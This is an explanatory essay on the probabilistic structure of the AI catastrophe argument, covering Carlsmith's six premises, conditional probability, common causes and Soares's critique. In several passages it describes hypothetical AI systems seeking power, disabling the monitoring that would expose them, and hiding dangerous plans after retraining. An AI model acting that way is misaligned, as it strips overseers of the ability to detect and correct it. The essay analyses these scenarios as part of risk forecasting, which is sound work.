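# Common causes behind several steps of the AI catastrophe argument

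## The catastrophe argument and its steps

The AI catastrophe argument is a line of reasoning about how humanity could permanently lose control of its own technology. In outline, people build AI systems that make plans and act on them, and that outperform humans at work that brings power. The systems have aims that their developers did not intend. Companies or governments use them anyway, and when the systems start gathering power for themselves, nobody manages to stop them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell all published versions of the argument before 2020.

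Estimates of how likely this is vary widely. Those collected in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) range from 99.99 percent, given by the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to that of Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, who thinks a nuclear holocaust is far more probable. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts the chance at 10 to 20 percent, but told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess. Axios also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that current systems cannot cause a loss of control, so the dispute is about future systems.

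If two people who disagree each give only one probability for the whole argument, they have little to discuss. One may doubt that anyone will build such systems, while the other expects governments to shut them down in time. Giving a probability for each step at least shows where they disagree.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, split the argument into six premises that would have to be true by 2070 for the catastrophe to happen by that date. He gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier premises hold. The short labels below come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), a critical paper that treats Carlsmith's version as a leading formulation. The last column shows how many of 1,000 imagined futures are left after each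 premise.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Futures left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: developers can build powerful, planning AI systems at a bearable cost | 65% | 650 |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 520 |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power against their developers' wishes are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 208 |
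| Power-seeking: some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 135 |
| Disempowerment: this grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 54 |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe, a drastic cut in the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 51 |

Fifty-one futures in 1,000 is about 5 percent, and that was Carlsmith's overall estimate in April 2021.

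The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to work out what they would gain from having power over people. His 65 percent for Possibility is a judgement about *timelines*, meaning how many years remain until AI reaches a stated level, such as outperforming people at most intellectual work. He does not argue for the figure in the report and invites readers with other forecasts to substitute their own.

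Carlsmith's main reason for accepting Incentives is that systems that can plan would be useful, since much of what people want done, from running a company to designing an experiment, seems to require planning. He uses "incentive" broadly. If the only cheap way to make a table is out of flammable wood, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. Most of the 20 percent probability he leaves for the premise being false comes from the chance that collections of narrow, specialised systems do the valuable work instead. He is wary of his intuition here because people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities a machine will need for a given task.

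*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, and not to seek power against their wishes. A misaligned system, in Carlsmith's usage, competently pursues the wrong thing. He compares it to an employee who steals from the company rather than one who gives a bad presentation. He requires a system to behave well only in the situations it will actually meet in use. He still worries, because present training methods select systems by how well they score on measured behaviour, and developers neither directly control nor understand the resulting objectives. But he thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that regulation, liability and public backlash would make firms hesitate over a doubtful system. He therefore gives this premise a probability of 40 percent, and he sounds less sure of it than of the others.

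The threshold for Power-seeking is a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects a good number of *warning shots* before failures of that size. These are harmful but survivable AI failures that could prompt people to correct course. (His own usage is a little wider and includes misbehaviour that researchers deliberately provoke in a laboratory.) So the premise can be true only if people see the warnings and respond inadequately. He finds that easy enough to believe, given how many actors there are, how much they differ in caution, and how badly countries have coordinated over climate change.

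Carlsmith gives a 40 percent chance that failures causing a trillion dollars in damage would escalate to the permanent loss of human control, a much more extreme outcome. He is more hopeful if takeoff is slow. *Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI moves from roughly human level to far beyond it, and a fast takeoff leaves little time between the first clear warning and systems too capable to contain. He gives the Catastrophe step 95 percent but admits that he has not thought about it very much.

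### Why the numbers can be multiplied

Each figure in the table is a *conditional probability*, the probability of one event given that another has happened. For example, suppose a commuter has to change trains, and her first train is late on 20 days in 100. She misses her connection 70 percent of the time when the first train is late, but only 5 percent of the time when it is on time. Over the 100 days she misses the connection 18 times, 14 of them after a late train and 4 after a punctual one. The probability of both a late train and a missed connection is therefore 20 percent times 70 percent, or 14 days in 100. Multiplying 20 percent by the overall rate of 18 percent would wrongly give fewer than 4 days.

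In symbols, where P(B | A) is the probability of B given A:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

The rule extends to a chain of any length, provided that each new factor is conditional on everything before it:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Nothing in this requires the events to be independent. Each factor simply takes its share of the cases that the earlier factors left over, as the last column of the table does. Carlsmith's multiplication is therefore valid:

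0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Multiplying unconditional probabilities is not valid in general. Thorstad restates the six premises as unconditional claims, and notes the change. This does no harm in a paper that argues about whether the claims are true, but a reader who assigned a probability to each restated claim and multiplied them would make the commuter's mistake.

The arithmetic is sound, but the numbers that go into it are hard to estimate. Carlsmith warns that people may find it hard to imagine *updating* on the earlier premises, that is, revising their whole picture of the world on learning that those premises came true, and so the premises "may get treated as less correlated than they are". To estimate the probability of Disempowerment, one has to picture a world in which developers have built the systems, alignment has proved hard, and firms or states have gone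 ahead so carelessly that they caused a trillion dollars of damage, probably after several warnings. The people in that world have already shown that they handle this technology badly. Anyone who writes down 40 percent from a general impression of how well governments cope with disasters has left out that evidence.

Carlsmith does make some upward adjustment. He writes that the probability of high-impact failures goes up a lot once he supposes strong incentives and hard alignment, and that things look dire once the damage has passed a trillion dollars. We can't tell from the figures whether he raised his estimates enough, but a larger adjustment would change the result considerably. Adding ten percentage points to each of Alignment difficulty, Power-seeking and Disempowerment, and leaving the rest unchanged, raises the product from 5.1 to 9.3 percent.

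As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He concedes that the check is weak, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises and had tried to keep his figures consistent. The short version has fewer conditions, so its probability should be no lower than the long version's. It is slightly lower, at 4.6 percent, but the gap is small enough to be due to rounding. The rewrite does show that the alignment premise depends on the incentives premise. The short version drops the incentives premise, and Carlsmith lowers the alignment figure from 40 to 35 percent because a misaligned system is less likely to look worth deploying without strong incentives. If alignment difficulty has a probability of 40 percent with strong incentives and 35 percent overall, and strong incentives have a probability of 80 percent,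 then alignment difficulty without them must have a probability of about 15 percent (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 15 = 35). The 15 is very rough because his inputs are round numbers, but the drop from 40 is large, and the six-premise version doesn't show it.

He also cautions that people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so a longer list of premises tends to produce a lower overall probability, but that condensing an argument into one or two premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. Power-seeking AI could also cause a catastrophe without every premise being true, he points out, and he would add a percentage point or two for that.

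For these reasons, the 5 percent is a rough estimate. With low-end guesses for every premise, Carlsmith got a product of about 0.1 percent, and with high-end guesses, about 40 percent. His central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood. Rohin Shah, who used his own figures for the premises in the Alignment Newsletter, got 3 to 4 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. The note includes no new figures for the separate premises, so it is unclear which of them he revised. He repeated the higher figure in March 2023. In November 2025, when he was leaving Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic, he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. That claim is broader than the one he made in 2021 and doesn't specify a date.

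### From six premises to four steps

To examine what ties the parts of the argument together, we can reduce its six premises to four steps: developers build agentic systems, alignment fails, someone deploys the systems anyway, and correction fails. *Correction* means noticing a dangerous failure and containing or reversing it before the harm is permanent.

| Step | Carlsmith's premises | Probability, given the earlier steps |
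|---|---|---|
| Built | Possibility and Incentives | 65% × 80% = 52% |
| Alignment fails | Alignment difficulty | 40% |
| Deployed anyway | Power-seeking | 65% |
| Correction fails | Disempowerment and Catastrophe | 40% × 95% = 38% |

The four figures still multiply to 5.1 percent, but the four steps do not match Carlsmith's premises exactly. Possibility and Incentives concern whether people can build the systems and have reason to, which is not quite the same as whether they do. Catastrophe is more a value judgement than an event, though at 95 percent it hardly affects the total. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) contains a similar table, which matches Carlsmith's premises to a different set of claims, and a note there describes the two lists as closely related but not identical.

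The premises in the middle are less clearly separated. Carlsmith's alignment premise already refers to deployment, since the misaligned systems have to look attractive enough for someone to use. His main doubt about Power-seeking is that people might respond well to warning shots, which is correction at an early stage. Better drafting would remove some of this overlap, but probably not all of it, because his reasons for different premises share considerations such as competition. Competition makes a doubtful system more tempting to deploy and puts pressure on careful developers to follow careless ones. Later it also makes containment harder, if the cautious are working with safer but weaker systems than everyone else.

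The leading arguments for Alignment difficulty and for Power-seeking also overlap. Thorstad observes that both rely on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals will all tend to pursue power because power helps with nearly any goal. He thinks those arguments fail. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other things. Power might likewise be useful to an AI system that would not disempower humanity to get it. The case for both premises weakens if he is right about how such systems will turn out. But if capable systems are strongly drawn to power, both premises become more probable, and anyone who had estimated them separately would have to raise both estimates.

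So a single fact about the world can affect how likely several steps are, whichever way it turns out. What could make all four steps more likely together, and by how much?

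## Common causes, direct links and shared opinion

If news came that alignment had failed at a leading AI company, many people would think it less likely that anyone could contain the damage. It matters whether they think so because of a common cause, a direct link or a shared opinion.

A *driver* is a background fact about the world, often not directly observable, that changes the probability of two or more steps. Careless government might be one. A driver is a *common cause* of two steps if it makes them correlated although neither causes the other. A *direct link* is a causal connection in which one step makes a later step more or less likely, as when a misaligned system disables the monitoring that would have exposed it. *Shared opinion* is a connection in the forecaster's thinking. Someone who is gloomy about technology may give both steps a high probability for that reason, even if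 the steps are unrelated.

Safety engineers separate common causes from direct links. *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO, 2018), an international standard for car electronics, calls it a "cascading failure" when one part's failure makes another part fail, and a "common cause failure" when a single root cause, such as a voltage surge, directly makes both fail. A cascading failure can also be the root of a common cause failure. Something similar could happen with AI. A misaligned system that is good at deceiving people might win approval for its release and later conceal the harm it does. Alignment failure would then have a direct link to both later steps and would also make them more likely to occur together, much as a common cause does.

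### Screening off

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that if two events happen together more often than chance would produce, either one causes the other or they have an earlier common cause. His widow published this principle in 1956. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) repeats his example of a travelling theatre troupe. The leading man and the leading lady seldom fall ill, but when one does, the other often does too, because they eat at the same restaurants and the food is sometimes bad. In the encyclopedia's version, each actor is ill on 17 percent of nights. If their illnesses were unrelated, both would be ill on about 3 percent of nights, but both are ill on about 7 percent.

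In symbols, the two illnesses A and B are correlated if

P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B)

For C to be their common cause in Reichenbach's sense, C must make each of them more likely, and the correlation must disappear once we know about C:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

The same equation must hold when C is absent. Once we know whether the food was bad, learning that the leading man is ill gives us no further reason to think the leading lady is ill. Reichenbach called this *screening off*.

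The same arithmetic works for two steps of the catastrophe argument. Take an imaginary driver with a 30 percent chance of being present. Alignment fails with a probability of 80 percent if the driver is present and 30 percent if it is absent. For correction to fail, the probabilities are 70 and 20 percent. ("Correction fails" here means that people would mishandle a dangerous failure if one arose, so it has a probability even in worlds where alignment succeeds.) Neither step affects the other. In 1,000 imagined worlds, this gives:

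| | Worlds | Alignment fails | Correction fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver present | 300 | 240 | 210 | 168 |
| Driver absent | 700 | 210 | 140 | 42 |
| All | 1,000 | 450 | 350 | 210 |

Correction fails in 35 percent of all worlds. It fails in 210 of the 450 worlds where alignment has failed, or about 47 percent. The second figure is higher because alignment failure is evidence that the driver is present. It is present in 240 of those 450 worlds, or 53 percent, compared with 30 percent of all worlds.

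If we already know that the driver is present, learning whether alignment failed doesn't change the probability that correction fails. Among the worlds with the driver, correction fails in 168 of the 240 where alignment failed and in 42 of the 60 where it succeeded, which is 70 percent in both cases. Without the driver, the rate is 20 percent whether or not alignment failed.

A driver connects two steps only if we are unsure whether it is present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* makes this point about common causes in general. If our imaginary driver were certain to be present, alignment would fail in 80 percent of worlds, correction in 70 percent, and both in 56 percent, which is the product of the two. So a fact that everyone knows, such as that several companies are competing to build advanced AI, can make every step more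 likely without making any step evidence for another. The dependence comes from what we don't know, such as how reckless the competition will become.

Real cases are also more complicated than the table. If two steps have two separate common causes, they will remain correlated after we account for one, because the other still connects them. Describing a common cause too coarsely has a similar effect, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*. If we know only that competition is "high", for example, it could still be anywhere from brisk to desperate, and desperate competition would make both steps more likely. A correlation that remains after we account for one common cause is therefore weak evidence of a direct link.

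Finally, a correlation between steps is evidence of a common cause only if the steps are distinct events. If two regions of a dartboard overlap, a dart that lands in one will often land in the other, and explaining this requires no common cause beyond the throw. Carlsmith's middle premises overlap in wording, which produces some correlation in roughly this way.

### Observing a failure and forcing one

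The 47 percent figure applies when someone observes that alignment has failed, but not when someone *makes* it fail. Suppose a saboteur corrupts the training in all 1,000 worlds. Alignment now fails in every world, but the driver is still present in only 300 and correction still fails in 350, so the probability that correction fails stays at 35 percent. Because we know the saboteur caused the alignment failure, that failure is no longer evidence about the driver.

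The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes "do" for forcing an event, to distinguish it from observing one:

P(correction fails | alignment fails) ≈ 0.47

P(correction fails | do(alignment fails)) = 0.35

Similarly, a barometer's reading drops before a storm because the air pressure has dropped, but pushing the needle down would not cause a storm.

Forcing makes a difference if there is a direct link. Suppose alignment failure itself adds ten percentage points to the probability that correction fails, on top of the driver's influence and whether or not the driver is present.

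| Probability that correction fails if we | Common cause only | With a direct link too |
|---|---|---|
| Observe alignment failing | 47% | 57% |
| Force alignment to fail | 35% | 45% |
| Force alignment to succeed | 35% | 35% |
| Observe alignment succeeding | 25% | 25% |

In the middle column, solving alignment would not make correction more reliable, though someone who looked only at the observed figures, 47 and 25 percent, might conclude that it would. Solving alignment would still be well worth doing, since this catastrophe needs both failures, but in worlds where the solution didn't hold, people would be no better at correction than before. Removing the driver would improve both steps, and the number of worlds where both fail would drop from 210 to 60. With a direct link, work on alignment would also improve correction somewhat.

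These cases are hard to tell apart using real data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who sets a barometer by hand, but chooses the setting after checking the air pressure. The reading still correlates with the weather, although it doesn't affect the weather. Comparisons between AI companies could mislead us in the same way. If careful companies are the ones that adopt a new alignment technique, and they also handle accidents well, the technique will appear to help them handle accidents.

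Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider how common causes should affect the choice of safety research. Suppose a developer uses ten safety techniques, each with a 10 percent chance of failing, and any one of them is enough to prevent disaster. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they all fail under the same conditions, the chance is still 10 percent, and nine of the techniques add no protection. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions for failure are shared, including an unwillingness to make the sacrifices needed for safety and sudden jumps in capability. They would often prioritize a technique that fails under different conditions from the rest, even over a more reliable one. The analysis is theoretical and covers safeguards within the alignment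 step rather than the whole chain, but the two conditions mentioned above could plausibly affect later steps too.

### Hidden faults and hurried releases

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, described some ways he expected the development of advanced AI to go badly. In one of them, a company finds its AI system drawing up plans to kill everyone. The company retrains the system until the plans no longer appear, then goes ahead despite critics' warnings that the retraining has only hidden the behaviour.

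An alignment failure can directly make correction harder, without any change in the company, its rivals or its regulators. A system that has learned to hide its faults looks just as fit for release as an aligned one, and once it starts doing harm, investigators have less evidence to work with.

Alignment failure could also make the later steps less likely. In his reply to Soares, Carlsmith thought that the head of an AI company who literally saw such plans would do much more than order some retraining. He was less sure about subtler misbehaviour. A misaligned system that fails early and in plain view probably makes release less likely and correction easier. Whether alignment failure raises or lowers the probability of the later steps therefore depends largely on how well the system conceals it.

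Rivalry may lead two developers, each afraid that the other will get ahead, to release early and to cut their testing, so that more faults survive. In an extreme case given by Soares, a team knows that its system is unsafe but decides that releasing its own version is the smaller risk, because a state already has a copy of the code and is using it recklessly. Carlsmith found this "pretty imaginable".

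Now suppose somebody gives one of the developers all the missing tests, free and without delay. Its system is more likely to be aligned, but the rival is just as close behind, and the pressure to release whatever is ready hasn't changed. Rivalry is a common cause because it raised the probability of both steps, and improving one step doesn't remove that pressure from the other.

The thought experiment separates the two mechanisms, but an actual accident could easily involve both. Rivalry would also strengthen the direct link, because a system can hide its faults more easily from people who have skipped half their tests. And a developer who sees the results of the extra tests may decide to wait.

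### Soares and Carlsmith on an underlying force

Soares thought that Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent was far too low. For the three-premise version of the argument, he gave probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. Much of the gap comes from disagreements about AI and about how competent people are. But Soares also objected to the method, and worried more than Carlsmith had about long lists of premises. If a cautious person puts each step near 50 percent, the product will be near 1 in 64 for six steps and 1 in 8 for three, almost regardless of the subject.

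Properly conditional probabilities should prevent this, and Soares gave two reasons to expect them to rise steeply from step to step. First, he wrote that worlds that get through the first stages "likely contain some underlying force driving a correlation between all the stages". The table of 1,000 worlds relies on the same reasoning, since learning of the alignment failure raised the probability of the driver from 30 to 53 percent. Second, the future tends to surprise people, so if someone correctly predicts the first stage or two, their way of thinking probably deserves more trust about the remaining stages. Soares suspected that he had not allowed for this enough. His quick estimates for the six-premise version multiplied to about 69 percent.

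Carlsmith agreed with the general idea and named some candidates for the force: a fast or concentrated takeoff, perhaps "general civilizational incompetence", and the possibility that Yudkowsky is simply right about most things. But he didn't think one force in the world would connect everything. The ease of alignment seemed to him "pretty uncorrelated, in a metaphysical sense" with timelines and with the quality of civilization's response. This is plausible, because whether a training method gives an AI system the intended aims is a technical question, and it would be odd if the answer depended on how well governments work.

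But Carlsmith's remark is about how hard the problem is, and the step in the chain is about whether developers solve it. Soares wrote that things can go wrong without alignment being extraordinarily hard, if it is too hard to finish in the time between the first team getting a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one. The length of that period depends on how many rivals there are and whether anyone can persuade them to wait. So alignment failure is closely related to the quality of institutions, even if the difficulty of alignment is unrelated to it.

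Carlsmith also said that some predictions really do consist of separate steps, such as the prediction that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you have won the lottery. Multiplying roughly independent probabilities is the right approach there. When an underlying factor connects the steps, he would make that factor a premise. For example, if Donald Trump's chances of a nomination depend mostly on whether he is an effective campaigner, a forecaster should estimate how likely that is, and then allow for the possibility that he wins without being one. Soares agreed that arguments differ in this way but still thought Carlsmith's numbers were far too low.

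Soares gives good reasons to think that the later probabilities should rise, but doesn't establish by how much. The amount depends on how uncertain we are about the common cause and how much it affects each step. The correction should also matter less to people who are already convinced. Soares gives every premise a probability of at least 85 percent, so he would learn little from seeing one of them come true. Someone with middling estimates, like Carlsmith, would learn more and should revise them by more.

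### Dependence in the world and in our uncertainty

Carlsmith called his best candidates for links between the ease of alignment and the other variables "epistemically-flavored", meaning that they have to do with knowledge. For example, if Yudkowsky turns out to be right about alignment, that is a reason to take his low opinion of governments more seriously, even though it doesn't cause governments to respond badly.

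Suppose pessimists give alignment failure and correction failure 80 percent each, optimists give them 20 percent each, and both groups consider the two steps independent. A newcomer who thinks each group is equally likely to be right gives each failure 50 percent. Her probability that both fail is 34 percent (half of 64 plus half of 4), not the 25 percent she would get by multiplying her two estimates. If she then learns that alignment has failed, her confidence in the pessimists rises from 50 to 80 percent, and her probability that correction fails rises from 50 to 68 percent.

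In this example, the two steps have no common cause and neither affects the other. The newcomer's estimates depend on each other because she doesn't know whom to believe. Shared opinion matters to a forecast here, but how much depends on why the pessimists' answers go together. A correct prediction about alignment is good evidence of their judgement of governments if their answers rest on a general understanding of how people handle new technology, but weak evidence if the answers go together only because pessimists are gloomy people.

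Nuclear safety analysts make the same distinction. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) 2017 guidance on uncertainty in risk assessments treats common cause failures separately from what it calls the "state-of-knowledge correlation". Several pumps in one system may fail together because of a shared cause, which is dependence in the world. The state-of-knowledge correlation arises when analysts estimate the failure rate of every pump of that type in the plant from the same data. If those data make the pumps look too reliable, the estimated failure rate is too low for all of them, including pumps that have no physical connection.

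Suppose two such pumps have the same failure probability, which is equally likely to be 1 percent or 9 percent. The average is 5 percent, and squaring it gives a 0.25 percent chance that both fail. The correct figure is the average of the two squares, (0.01 + 0.81) / 2 = 0.41 percent. The NRC warns that leaving out this correlation understates the average risk. It also says that allowing for common cause failures does not correct this error, so a model should include both the correlation and common cause failures.

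Both also belong in a probability of AI catastrophe. Carlsmith's figures are subjective probabilities, which express how confident a person is given what they don't know, including how intense competition will be and whose theory of AI is correct. The probability that correction fails *given* that alignment has failed should reflect everything we would learn from the alignment failure, about the world and about our own judgement.

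We can act only on the dependence in the world. Governments might be able to reduce competition between developers, and so make several steps less likely, but they can't make the pessimists wrong. If alignment turned out to be hard, the newcomer would be right to trust institutions less, but making alignment easier would not improve the institutions.

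## How much a common cause changes the joint probability

In the table of 1,000 imagined worlds, alignment and correction both failed in 210. Multiplying their overall failure rates, 45 and 35 percent, would give only about 158. The error can grow as more steps are added. To calculate the error, we need to know how likely the common cause is, and how likely each step is with and without it.

### Multiply first, then average

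In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) asked whether programs written separately for the same task would also fail separately. They gave the example of two coins that each land tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another. If one condition is picked at random for both coins, the chance of two tails is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 it would be if the tosses were independent, for the same reason as with the two pumps.

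The same procedure works for a driver D that is either present or absent. Multiply the steps' probabilities together for each case, then average the two products, weighting them by how likely each case is:

P(all steps) = P(D) × (product with D) + (1 − P(D)) × (product without D)

This assumes that the steps are independent once we know whether D is present. Statisticians call a model with this structure a Bernoulli mixture model. Lenders face the same problem when they estimate how likely borrowers are to default together. *Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022) treats defaults as independent given a set of economic factors, which are often unobservable.

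A step's *shift* is its probability with the driver minus its probability without it. The *covariance* of two steps is the amount by which the probability of both exceeds the product of their separate probabilities. With a yes-or-no driver it is

P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B) = P(D) × (1 − P(D)) × shift of A × shift of B

To see why, write p for P(D), a and b for the two probabilities without the driver, and s and t for the shifts. Then

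P(A and B) = p(a + s)(b + t) + (1 − p)ab = ab + p(at + bs + st)

P(A) × P(B) = (a + ps)(b + pt) = ab + p(at + bs) + p²st

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves p(1 − p)st. For the coins, that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.01. For alignment and correction in the 1,000 worlds, it is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0525, which accounts for the 52 or so worlds that multiplying the overall rates missed.

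Eckhardt and Lee concluded that separately written programs fail independently only if every input is equally likely to make them fail. Independence depends on how much the failure rate varies from one input to another, so a low overall rate is no evidence of it.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested 48 programs that AI agents had written from a single specification for a missile-launch decision. The agents ran on different models and wrote in three programming languages. At least two programs failed on 429 of one million random inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The faults were concentrated in two of the specification's fifteen conditions, where many of the programs calculated the wrong circle around three points. Groups of three programs that decided by majority vote still did better than single programs,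 failing on an average of 131 inputs rather than 387.

### Four steps and one driver

We can extend the two-step example to the whole chain by keeping the driver's 30 percent probability and adding figures for the other two steps. All the numbers are invented. "Deployed anyway" here means somebody would release a misaligned system if one existed.

| Step | With driver | Without driver | Overall | Shift, in points |
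|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built | 90% | 80% | 83% | 10 |
| Alignment fails | 80% | 30% | 45% | 50 |
| Deployed anyway | 80% | 40% | 52% | 40 |
| Correction fails | 70% | 20% | 35% | 50 |

With the driver, the four steps multiply to 40.3 percent. Without it, they multiply to only 1.9 percent. The weighted average is the true joint probability:

0.3 × 0.4032 + 0.7 × 0.0192 ≈ 0.134

Multiplying the overall column gives 0.83 × 0.45 × 0.52 × 0.35 ≈ 0.068. So a forecaster who estimated the overall probability of each step correctly, but multiplied them as if the steps were independent, would get 6.8 percent instead of the correct joint probability of 13.4 percent.

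If we follow 1,000 worlds through the chain, we can see where the difference comes from.

| Worlds left after | Driver present | Driver absent | Total | Share with driver | Step's probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 30% | |
| Built | 270 | 560 | 830 | 33% | 83% |
| Alignment fails | 216 | 168 | 384 | 56% | 46% |
| Deployed anyway | 173 | 67 | 240 | 72% | 62.5% |
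| Correction fails | 121 | 13 | 134 | 90% | 56% |

Most worlds without the driver drop out at earlier steps. Among the worlds where a misaligned system is in use, 72 percent have the driver, so correction is much more likely to fail in this group than across all worlds. The last column contains the conditional probabilities to multiply, and their product is 13.4 percent.

Each conditional probability is the step's overall probability plus an adjustment:

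P(step | earlier steps) = overall probability + (current belief in D − initial belief in D) × shift

For correction, this is 0.35 + (0.72 − 0.30) × 0.5 = 0.56. For alignment, the adjustment is about one percentage point, because learning that someone built the systems raises the probability that the driver is present only from 30 to 33 percent.

None of the steps is strongly correlated with any other. *Correlation* is covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1. For two events, this means dividing the covariance by the square root of P(A)(1 − P(A))P(B)(1 − P(B)). For alignment failure and correction failure, that gives 0.0525 / 0.237, or about 0.22, the highest correlation of any pair in the example. But the driver raises all four probabilities in the same worlds, and the increases multiply. The true joint probability is a third higher than the naive product for alignment and correction alone,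 85 percent higher with deployment added, and almost double with all four steps.

The size of the error also depends on how likely the driver is. Here are the results for other values of P(D), with the same probabilities for each step with and without the driver:

| P(D) | Product of overall probabilities | True joint probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 1.8 |
| 30% | 6.8% | 13.4% | 2.0 |
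| 50% | 12.6% | 21.1% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 33.0% | 36.5% | 1.1 |

Ignoring a common cause introduces little error in the joint probability when every step already has a high probability, as in Soares's figures. The error in percentage points is largest when the common cause has about a 50% chance of being present.

### Drivers that push steps in opposite directions

A driver might make the early steps more likely and the last one less likely. Suppose it causes so many small accidents that governments are on their guard by the time a serious one happens. Correction now fails 14 percent of the time with the driver and 44 percent without it. The overall rate is still 35 percent, since 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 44 = 35, and a forecaster who looked at each step separately would notice no change. But the joint probability is now

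0.3 × 0.576 × 0.14 + 0.7 × 0.096 × 0.44 ≈ 0.054

where 0.576 and 0.096 are the products of the first three steps with and without the driver. The result, 5.4 percent, is less than half the earlier 13.4 percent and also lower than the 6.8 percent from multiplying the overall rates. The worlds that reach the last step are still mostly worlds with the driver, but those are now the worlds where correction usually works.

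Engineers have tried to produce this kind of dependence deliberately. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that programs developed by different methods could in theory fail together less often than independent ones if the inputs that were hard for one program tended to be easy for another.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a ratio for measuring dependence between AI models that write software and those that check it. It divides the rate at which flaws get past both by the rate that independence would predict. A ratio above 1 means that the two fail together more often than independent systems would, and a ratio below 1 means less often. Applied to the four steps, the same calculation gives 2.0 for the original driver and 0.8 for the one that makes correction more reliable. Ghanem also points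 out that if two failure probabilities depend on a single factor and neither falls as the factor rises, their covariance can't be negative. This holds whether the factor has many levels or is a yes-or-no driver, so the ratio can fall below 1 only if the factor pushes some steps in opposite directions.

The direction of each shift matters as much as its size, because opposite shifts can cancel. If the first three steps stay as they are, the joint probability would return to 6.8 percent if correction were only about 16 percentage points less likely to fail with the driver than without it. The driver would still affect every step, and a forecaster who ignored it would get the right total by luck.

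If the driver had no effect on correction, the joint probability would be 8.4 percent, because alignment and deployment would still be linked. If it affected only correction, the four steps would be independent and 6.8 percent would be correct, because a driver must shift at least two steps to create any dependence between them. *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2004) describes the same effect in a nuclear reactor with two protection channels. If one channel is equally likely to fail in every type of emergency, the two fail independently, however much the other's chance of failure varies.

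Forecasters often know less than this. One might have a view on how the driver affects correction but only an overall figure for alignment. Bishop and colleagues had a similar problem. They could estimate how the reactor's hardware would perform in each type of emergency, but they had only an average failure rate for its software. They calculated the worst case by assigning as many of the software failures as possible to the emergencies in which the other channel's hardware was least reliable. In the 1,000 worlds, alignment fails in 450. The worst case puts 300 of those failures in the worlds with the driver, where correction fails 70 percent of the time, and the other 150 in worlds without it, where correction fails 20 percent of the time. Both steps then fail in 240 worlds, up from 210 in the example, so the forecaster can rule out a joint probability above 24 percent without knowing how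 the driver affects alignment.

This limit, like the other calculations, depends on the steps being independent once we know about the driver. Bishop and colleagues warn that if emergencies of the same type differ in difficulty, their worst case is too optimistic. Likewise, if we describe the driver too coarsely, the true joint probability could be higher than the formula gives.

### Steps that are nearly certain, and steps that are unlikely

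If a step would almost certainly happen anyway, a driver can't make it much more likely. Carlsmith's Catastrophe premise has a probability of 95 percent, so even a driver that made it certain would multiply that probability by only about 1.05. This limit is looser for building the systems, which has an overall probability of 83 percent and a shift of ten percentage points. Leaving that step out of the example lowers the ratio only from 2.0 to 1.85.

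A ten-point shift in a step's probability changes the joint probability far more when the step is unlikely. Suppose correction fails 10 percent of the time when the driver is present and never when it is absent, so that it fails 3 percent of the time overall. After the first three steps, the driver is present in 72 percent of the remaining worlds, so correction fails in 7.2 percent of them. Using 3 percent instead would make the joint probability too low by a factor of 2.4, even though the covariances involving correction are much smaller than before.

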